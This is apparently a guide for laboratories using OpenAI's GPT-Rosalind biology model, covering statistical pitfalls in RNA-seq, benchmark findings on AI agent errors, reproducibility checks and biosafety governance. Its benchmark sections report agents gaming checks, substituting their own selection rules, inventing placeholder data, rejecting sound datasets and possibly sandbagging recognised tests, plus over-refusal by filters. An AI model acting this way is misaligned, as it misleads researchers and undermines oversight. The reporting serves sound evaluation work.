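### Why p below 0.05 is not enough

DESeq2 gives each gene a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect on that gene. Even if the drug did nothing at all, each gene would have a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05:

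20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000

The lab would then have about 1,000 false leads. Some would have plausible links to heart disease, and GPT-Rosalind could probably write a convincing explanation for them.

The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives in the final list. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. It sorts the genes by p-value, smallest first, and gives the gene in position *k* a limit of *k* ÷ 20,000 × 0.05. The final list includes every gene up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

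In the invented experiment, that is gene number 400, with a p-value of 0.001:

400 ÷ 20,000 × 0.05 = 0.001

If no gene responded to the drug, about 20 of the 20,000 would still have p-values below 0.001 by chance. The lab can therefore expect at most about 20 false leads among its 400 genes, or 5%. If the drug did nothing, only those 20 or so would fall below 0.001, too few to meet the limit for position 400, and the method would usually return an empty list.

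A stricter rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of genes:

| Rule | p-value cutoff | Genes found | False positives expected if no gene responded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 0.05 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 0.001 | 400 | 20 at this cutoff |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.0000025 | 60 | 0.05 |

Controlling the false discovery rate suits a lab that will test several candidates and can tolerate a few failures. The Bonferroni correction makes more sense when the lab is about to spend a year breeding mice to study one gene. The researcher should check that the script filters on the adjusted p-value, not the raw one, since DESeq2 puts both in the same table. The size of the change matters too, because a statistically significant difference can be too small to affect the heart.

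### Why 6,000 cells are still six mice

With single-cell data, the lab must also choose which cells to keep. Under Tessl's *scrna-seq-qc*, Codex should base the limits for this choice on the data instead of a fixed template. Damaged cells often have a high share of RNA from mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, but healthy heart muscle cells also contain many mitochondria. A limit copied from a blood study could therefore remove the heart cells a lab wants to study. OpenAI's *Annotate scRNA-seq data* has Codex plot each limit and list how many cells each one removed, which makes this mistake easier to spot.

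Cell labels also need checking, because the plugin's built-in runner falls back on markers meant for blood cells if the lab supplies no matching reference. The workflow also looks for doublets, which are pairs of cells that share a barcode and look like one unusual cell. If the doublet program can't run, Codex should report the problem instead of quietly using another method.

A more serious error can occur when the lab compares treated and control animals. Suppose it measures 1,000 connective-tissue cells from each of the six hearts. A poorly written script treats these as 3,000 independent observations per group, although cells from one mouse share the same genes, age and sample handling.

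For one gene, suppose the average activity varies between mice with a standard deviation of 0.2, and cells within a mouse vary with a standard deviation of 1. The drug has no effect, but by chance the two groups differ by 0.15. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, depends on what the lab counts:

- Counting cells: √(1.04 × 2 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.026
- Counting mice: √((0.04 + 1 ÷ 1,000) × 2 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.165

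The difference is 5.7 standard errors if each cell is treated as a separate sample, with a p-value of about one in 80 million, but only 0.9 standard errors if each mouse is, with a p-value of about 0.4. If every gene varied like this one, the cell-level test would give about three-quarters of them a p-value below 0.05 even if the drug had no effect. False-discovery correction can't fix this, because it only works if the original p-values are valid.

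Increasing the number of cells to 10,000 per mouse would lower the correct standard error only from 0.165 to 0.164, while using six mice per group would lower it to about 0.117. The simplest solution is pseudobulk analysis, which adds up the counts for one cell type within each mouse. The lab can then analyze the six resulting columns, one per mouse, like bulk data. OpenAI's single-cell skill file covers filtering, labeling and plotting but not this comparison, so the researcher should ask for pseudobulk explicitly.

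### Mistakes AI agents make

A completed run is weak evidence that the result is correct. In *BioAgent Bench* (2026), leading agents completed most standard pipelines, but they often validated inputs poorly and used superficial rules to choose files. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) traced one failure to an agent that had not converted gene names to the format the next program needed.

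Models have more trouble with longer analyses. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 12 models on 97 analyses based on published studies, split into 662 steps. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.57 out of 1. Agents often returned far more or far fewer results than the task required, or replaced the task's selection rule with their own. Some tested only a list of candidate genes they had written themselves instead of the whole dataset. The heart lab can catch this by comparing the script with the approved plan and checking the log to confirm that the agent tested about 20,000 genes, not 200.

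Scores dropped by 0.06 to 0.12 at the second step and usually stayed below the starting level. Restating the plan at each stage and pointing Codex to the saved files may therefore help. When the agents learned that an answer had failed, their scores improved by 0.09 to 0.13, but Shaked and Nagisetty warn that some of this gain may come from trying answers until one passed. Researchers should tell Codex which step looks wrong rather than ask it to keep trying until it finds the gene they hoped for.

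Agents can also be too suspicious. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in some real datasets and left others intact. Across eight models, agents correctly accepted the sound data in only 19 of 64 cases. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score but accepted just one of eight sound datasets. A warning from the model is therefore a reason to check the data before deciding whether to discard them.

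Some errors look like normal output. In one DISCERN task, an agent has to find regions of the genome that carry a broad chemical mark. The software's default setting is meant for narrow marks, so it breaks the regions into pieces but still returns a result that looks complete. Agents that noticed a problem did not always act on it fully. In 126 of the 425 evaluations where the agent got full credit for recognizing the problem, it got only half credit for reflecting it in its conclusions.

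Neither study tested GPT-Rosalind, but both included OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is based on. There is little reason to expect GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to be free of these errors.

### Checks before anyone relies on the result

The lab should open every paper cited for a claim it plans to publish. A real citation can still mislead if the claim is about heart tissue but the study used skeletal muscle, or if the study found that a gene was active in diseased tissue without showing that the gene caused the disease. The person checking should find the relevant figure or sentence and write down the species, the tissue and the direction of the effect.

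Next, someone should rerun the code in a new folder containing only the raw data, the sample sheet and the script. This catches steps that worked only because an earlier version had left a file behind. It can also expose invented data. *BixBench3* (2026) lists synthetic or placeholder values as a type of agent failure, including cases where they hide an analysis that did not work. According to Tessl's *ngs-runtime-env*, the sequencing plugin can record which reference files a project used and report, before a rerun, any that have changed.

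Asking the model the same question twice is not enough to check its result. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose nearly the same genes across ten runs with the same data, but their lists could still differ from DESeq2's. Some answers contained invalid gene identifiers.

A test with a known answer is more informative. The lab can download counts from six untreated mice, pick 100 active genes at random and double their counts in three animals. A sound analysis should recover many of those 100 genes and few others. The lab can also swap the drug and vehicle labels on samples from one processing day of its own experiment. The gene list should shrink sharply, and if it hardly changes, the script may not be using the labels.

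Real swaps are often visible in the data. Female mice strongly express the gene *Xist*, while males normally don't, so a supposed male with high *Xist* expression may have the wrong label. *Xist* won't reveal a swap between mice of the same sex, but genes known to respond to the drug might. To look for batch effects, the lab can color the PCA plot by processing day, technician and sequencing run. If the samples group by technician more clearly than by treatment, the lab needs to recheck the design formula.

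Finally, someone who didn't run the analysis should review it. The reviewer should read the question, the sample sheet and the quality report before the gene list, and write down which comparison and exclusions seem right before opening the script. They should also check that the conclusions account for each warning in the quality report. For example, if the report flags a sample as doubtful, the paper should show how excluding it affects the results.

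### What to record in the methods section

The sequencing plugin saves its settings, software versions and logs with each run, which provides much of what the methods section needs. For the heart experiment, the authors could write:

> We used GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research in Codex from 11 to 22 January 2027 to write analysis code and suggest explanations for the results. We counted reads with Salmon 1.10.3 and GENCODE mouse release M36. We compared three drug-treated and three vehicle-treated mice in DESeq2 1.46.0, using the formula ~ day + treatment with vehicle as the baseline. We tested 20,000 genes and report those with a false discovery rate below 5%. We excluded no samples. An author who had not run the analysis reran the code from the raw reads and read every paper cited to support a candidate gene.

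The versions here are examples, so the lab should copy the exact model name from the model picker and add the versions of Codex and the plugin. If the lab dropped a sample or changed a threshold after seeing the results, it should say so and explain why. For a single-cell study, the lab should also report the number of animals, the number of cells from each, the filtering limits and the method used to label cell types.

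The raw counts, sample sheet and final script belong in a public archive if the data terms allow it. If the model ranked anything using the literature, the supplement can include the saved prompts and answers that produced the ranking. Journals set their own rules for disclosing AI use, so labs should check them before submitting.

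## Biological safeguards and the argument over restricted access

OpenAI does not sell GPT-Rosalind to everyone because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses. A question usually doesn't show who is asking or why, so a developer that wants its model to answer dual-use questions has to learn more about its users.

### How OpenAI rates biological risk

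OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which models need extra protection. The framework covers abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement that could lead to severe harm. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of creating a threat without human help when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

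OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High but not Critical in biology and chemistry. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, approved the safeguards before release. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5, because the extra training data was unrelated to that ability.

OpenAI's public models also have the High rating, so the rating alone doesn't explain the restrictions on GPT-Rosalind. ChatGPT agent was the first to receive it, in July 2025. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest. GPT-Rosalind differs from these models mainly in its safeguards.

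The ratings also depend on judgment. OpenAI acknowledges that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would develop a biological weapon and can't definitively predict real misuse. Asking novices to try to develop one with and without the model would be unethical and illegal, so evaluators use safer substitutes.

### The dangerous-capability tests

OpenAI ran six such tests on GPT-Rosalind-5.5:

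| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Correct serious mistakes in published lab protocols (108 questions) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why unpublished protocols failed (52 protocols, three questions each) |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that people usually gain in a lab |
| Virology troubleshooting | Choose likely causes and fixes for failed experiments, when several answers can be right |
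| Protein binding | Pick the one protein in five that attaches to a target |
| DNA design | Design sequences that attract transcription factors, the proteins that control genes |

The troubleshooting tests matter because written protocols leave a lot out. Scientists learn from practice how hard to shake a tube or what healthy cells look like, and beginners often fail without this experience. A model that supplied this knowledge would remove an obstacle for both honest students and dangerous novices. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used themselves, so the model could not find the answers online.

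In the protein test, standard prediction software rates all five candidates as good, so its scores can't identify the right one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. OpenAI proposed 50% as the level of concern because biology projects have many steps and errors compound. If each step of a five-step project works 20% of the time, the project has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of succeeding without repeating a step. At 50% per step, the chance is 1 in 32. The threshold is still somewhat arbitrary, since a team that notices a failed step can repeat it.

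OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology troubleshooting. It did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses roughly ten times as much computing to answer. The extra computing therefore seems to have improved these abilities more than the specialized training did. In DNA design, GPT-Rosalind fell well short of OpenAI's threshold for concern, which was beating a simple, freely available program 80% of the time.

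For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI kept the four tests of troubleshooting and knowledge and replaced the other two with four new tests. The new tests cover the protein shell of AAV, a virus that gene therapies use as a carrier; the function of SHP2, a signaling protein; how coronaviruses enter cells; and how bacterial viruses evolve together with plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange. The addendum also has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

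A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly, so tests can miss some of its abilities. Mowshowitz (2026) raised this concern in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's system card for its newest general models, when the models' scores on some biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz doubted that the models had reached the Critical level in biology but was not confident.

### Four layers of protection

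OpenAI protects GPT-Rosalind-5.5 mainly by vetting organizations. It also trains the model to refuse malicious requests, monitors use and imposes security duties on customers. In vetting, OpenAI reviews an applicant's research and controls. It also verifies the business and runs compliance checks on applicants outside government, which can expose a fake company.

In biology, the model's own refusals are narrower than those of a general model, but it keeps GPT-5.5's refusals on harmful hacking.

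For its flagship general models, OpenAI uses separate automated filters that can block a risky answer before the user sees it. It does not use such blocking for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It still looks for misuse using automated classifiers and information about the account and the customer, and specialists may review suspicious cases. Honest researchers are therefore less likely to lose an answer halfway through an analysis, but if a malicious request gets past the model, OpenAI may discover it only after the user has the answer.

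GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no blocking filter as a backup when the model fails to refuse a hazardous request, so its refusals matter more, and refusals can weaken from one version to the next. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, found an example while testing a general model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of one hazardous task, while earlier OpenAI models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Customers would not have noticed the weakness, because the versions with full safeguards had always refused every request.

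OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent, use that doesn't match the approved purpose, and important changes in who uses the model. It can respond by asking the customer for information, adding monitoring, narrowing access or withdrawing it. If the heart-muscle lab starts a project on a dangerous virus, the PI should tell OpenAI before anyone uses GPT-Rosalind for it.

The June system card contains results on what the model can do, but none on how well these protections work. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model refuses harmful requests or how much simulated misuse its monitoring catches, so outsiders can't calculate how much risk remains.

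### What the Research and Discovery tiers allow

The two tiers of approval let OpenAI match the safeguards to the work. OpenAI says the Discovery tier is suitable for reviewing literature, analyzing biological data, writing scientific code, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The mouse-heart RNA-sequencing project would fit entirely within this tier. The Research tier is for "frontier biological work", which OpenAI does not define on its help page.

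Discovery includes only the 5.5 model and has stricter monitoring, and a lab needs another review to move to Research. OpenAI's help page does not explain what the Discovery safeguards block, and the June system card does not mention tiers, so a Discovery lab can't rule out automatic filtering of its answers.

Both tiers cover only internal work by authorized people, so a lab can't lend a login to a collaborator at another university.

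For most academic labs, Discovery is probably enough. A PI who thinks the lab needs Research should collect real questions that a general model or the Discovery model has refused, and explain in a sentence why each one matters to the project. Ten such questions would show the need better than a general statement that the lab does advanced biology. If none of the questions are sensitive, the PI can skip another review.

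### What safeguards cost honest researchers

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures both errors a safeguard can make: helping with a hazardous request and refusing a harmless one. Experts with PhD-level training wrote its 542 prompts, which SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) divides into three classes:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** covers a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict.
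- **Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern** covers potentially risky topics that SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to ask about.
- **Related Biology** covers harmless questions, including some that come close to the boundary.

The refuse score is the share of prompts in the first two classes that a model refuses. The permit score is the share of Related Biology prompts it answers. Neither means much alone, because a model that refused every question would have a perfect refuse score and a permit score of zero.

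| Model and time of test | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November 2026 | about 80% | 97–99% |

In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to answer nearly two-thirds of the benign prompts. A week later, its answer rate on those prompts had risen by 19 percentage points, while its refusals of hazardous prompts had barely changed. The earlier filters had therefore been blocking many harmless questions for almost no measurable gain in safety. Grok 4.7 answered nearly all the benign prompts but also about a fifth of the hazardous ones.

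A heart or plant lab would probably get fewer refusals than these permit scores suggest, because BioTIER deliberately includes benign questions near the boundary. A virology or toxicology lab works near that boundary every day. If a student there had asked 30 questions like the benchmark's, Opus 5.5 would have answered about 11 in October and 17 in November. Rewording a refused question doesn't always work, and the student may give up on a useful experiment or switch to a tool with weaker safeguards.

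Scores can also change without a new model. When SecureBio repeated its tests on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the refuse score had risen from 46% to 74%, and separate filters were doing almost all the blocking, where the model itself had declined before. A PI who rejected a general model in the summer because of its refusals should retry the same questions before applying for GPT-Rosalind.

BioTIER scores should be interpreted differently for a model with vetted users. By SecureBio's reasoning, such a model should still refuse the Catastrophe Avoidance prompts but answer many of the dual-use ones. Its combined refuse score would then be lower than a good public model's by design. Scoring the two classes separately would be a better test of GPT-Rosalind.

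### The case for vetting users

OpenAI argues that people who defend against biological threats should get a meaningful advantage from frontier AI, and that trusted access can provide it. This argument and SecureBio's middle category of questions both depend on a developer being able to give people it has checked more help than it gives everyone else.

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 people who want answers to sensitive biology questions, ten mean harm. A public model has to treat them all much the same. If vetting admits 20,000 honest researchers and only one of the ten, it keeps out nine dangerous users. If it admits two of the ten, it does no better than a lottery, because it has accepted about one in five from each group. The argument for restricted access therefore depends on vetting that excludes a larger share of dangerous people than of honest ones.

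In the example, nearly 80,000 honest people still can't get answers. Much of the dispute is about who they are.

### Objections and replies

Organizations with lawyers, security staff and an existing contract can pass a review more easily than a small lab can. The Academic Plan reduces this advantage, but only in the United States. OpenAI can reply that organizations elsewhere can apply on commercial terms and that it offers free general models to researchers worldwide, but neither option fully helps a poor lab abroad whose legitimate questions those models refuse.

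There is a safety argument for reviewing small labs closely, but not for excluding them by country. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman of the research organization GovAI warn that AI may lead more under-resourced labs to work with dangerous materials without adequate biosafety capacity. They are concerned about accidents by well-meaning people. A review could address this by asking about equipment, training and supervision, since a lab's size or wealth doesn't determine whether it has them.

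Approving a lab also does not screen every member. The PI can fill an Academic Plan workspace with 29 other people, some of whom may be new to the lab. OpenAI makes customers responsible for limiting access and managing the risk of misuse by insiders, and uses its own monitoring as a second check.

That answer is incomplete, because holding a scientific post does not guarantee safe conduct. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discussed five cases Anthropic had found of scientists using Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. The cases suggest that monitoring can find worrying work by trained people, although nobody can count the cases it missed. They don't establish that the scientists wanted to build weapons. Gounder also objected that Anthropic had acted voluntarily, with no legal safeguards requiring developers to do so.

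Checking every member individually would be safer, but it would take more time and expose more personal information. A reasonable compromise would be to individually check only the members who want the fewest restrictions. A student who uses GPT-Rosalind to plot gene activity in mice doesn't need the same scrutiny as one who works with a dangerous pathogen.

The hardest objection to answer is that general models now do much of the same work, and restricting a specialized model can't keep abilities from the public if a stronger general model already has them. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's High rating in biology for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. SecureBio found that an early version of Astra scored about 61% on a virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Astra's score counts only the questions it answered, and its filters were off. OpenAI has also shown that its general GPT-6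 models can design proteins that bind in laboratory tests.

OpenAI can still defend the restriction because customers use those general models with safeguards in place. In SecureBio's test of a hazardous task, the underlying model could do much of the work, but every version with full safeguards refused. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses less and has no real-time filter, so it needs another form of protection. Vetting serves this purpose by restricting who can get the model's help.

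This defense is convincing for sensitive questions but much weaker for everyday work. If GPT-6.2 Sol can summarize the literature on a heart gene without vetting, a review adds little safety when GPT-Rosalind does the same job. OpenAI could offer everyone a version with ordinary filters and review only the people who need those filters relaxed. The Discovery tier is a step toward treating ordinary work separately, but it still requires approval.

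Another group of critics wants trusted access tested more thoroughly. In GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, Sudarshan, Zaheed Kara, Matthew van der Merwe, John Halstead and colleagues find that developers' evaluations have focused on standard public releases and covered trusted access less consistently. They recommend that developers evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access programs, report how well safeguards resist misuse, set up procedures for incidents after release, and specify a response to each level of capability.

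OpenAI has taken a partial step by publishing separate system cards for GPT-Rosalind rather than assuming that a specialized model has the same abilities as its base. It can fairly be criticized for not providing measurements of its safeguards. OpenAI could hire testers to pose as applicants and as malicious members of approved labs, then publish how many it caught without revealing the methods that worked. This would show whether vetting works better than the lottery in the example.

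### What the PI is responsible for

The PI first decides who needs the model. OpenAI expects approved customers to give each user no more access than the work requires and to prepare new users properly. In the twelve-person heart lab, the four members who analyze data might need GPT-Rosalind, while the others can use a general model. The PI can explain the approved purpose when adding each person.

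An experiment suggested by GPT-Rosalind must follow the same safety rules as any other. At institutions that receive NIH funding for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA, a biosafety committee oversees that work. If GPT-Rosalind suggests using AAV to carry a new gene into mouse hearts, the PI should check whether the lab's existing approval covers it before anyone orders materials.

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. A lab must register to hold them, and each person with access must pass an FBI security risk assessment. These rules are much stricter than OpenAI's process of approving a lab and letting the PI select its members. OpenAI's approval does not replace any of the program's requirements.

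The federal government also has a policy on dual-use research, issued in May 2024. It covers federally funded experiments with certain pathogens and toxins if the work could, for example, make an agent more harmful or harder to treat. It also covers work that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. The PI makes the initial assessment and refers possible cases to the institution's review body. For research done only on computers, the policy encourages oversight but generally doesn't require it.

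The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, an executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and called for a pause in funding for some especially dangerous research. In September 2026, Gounder still saw gaps in the federal rules for risky research. A PI should ask the university's biosafety office which requirements currently apply, including any conditions in the lab's grants.

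The assessment has to continue during the project because a harmless plan can become risky. Suppose a lab asks GPT-Rosalind why some bacteria survive an antibiotic, and the model proposes making other strains resistant to test its explanation. The PI should pause that part of the work and take the proposal to the biosafety office, even if the model has written a complete protocol. The office can decide whether a safer strain or a different experiment would answer the same question.
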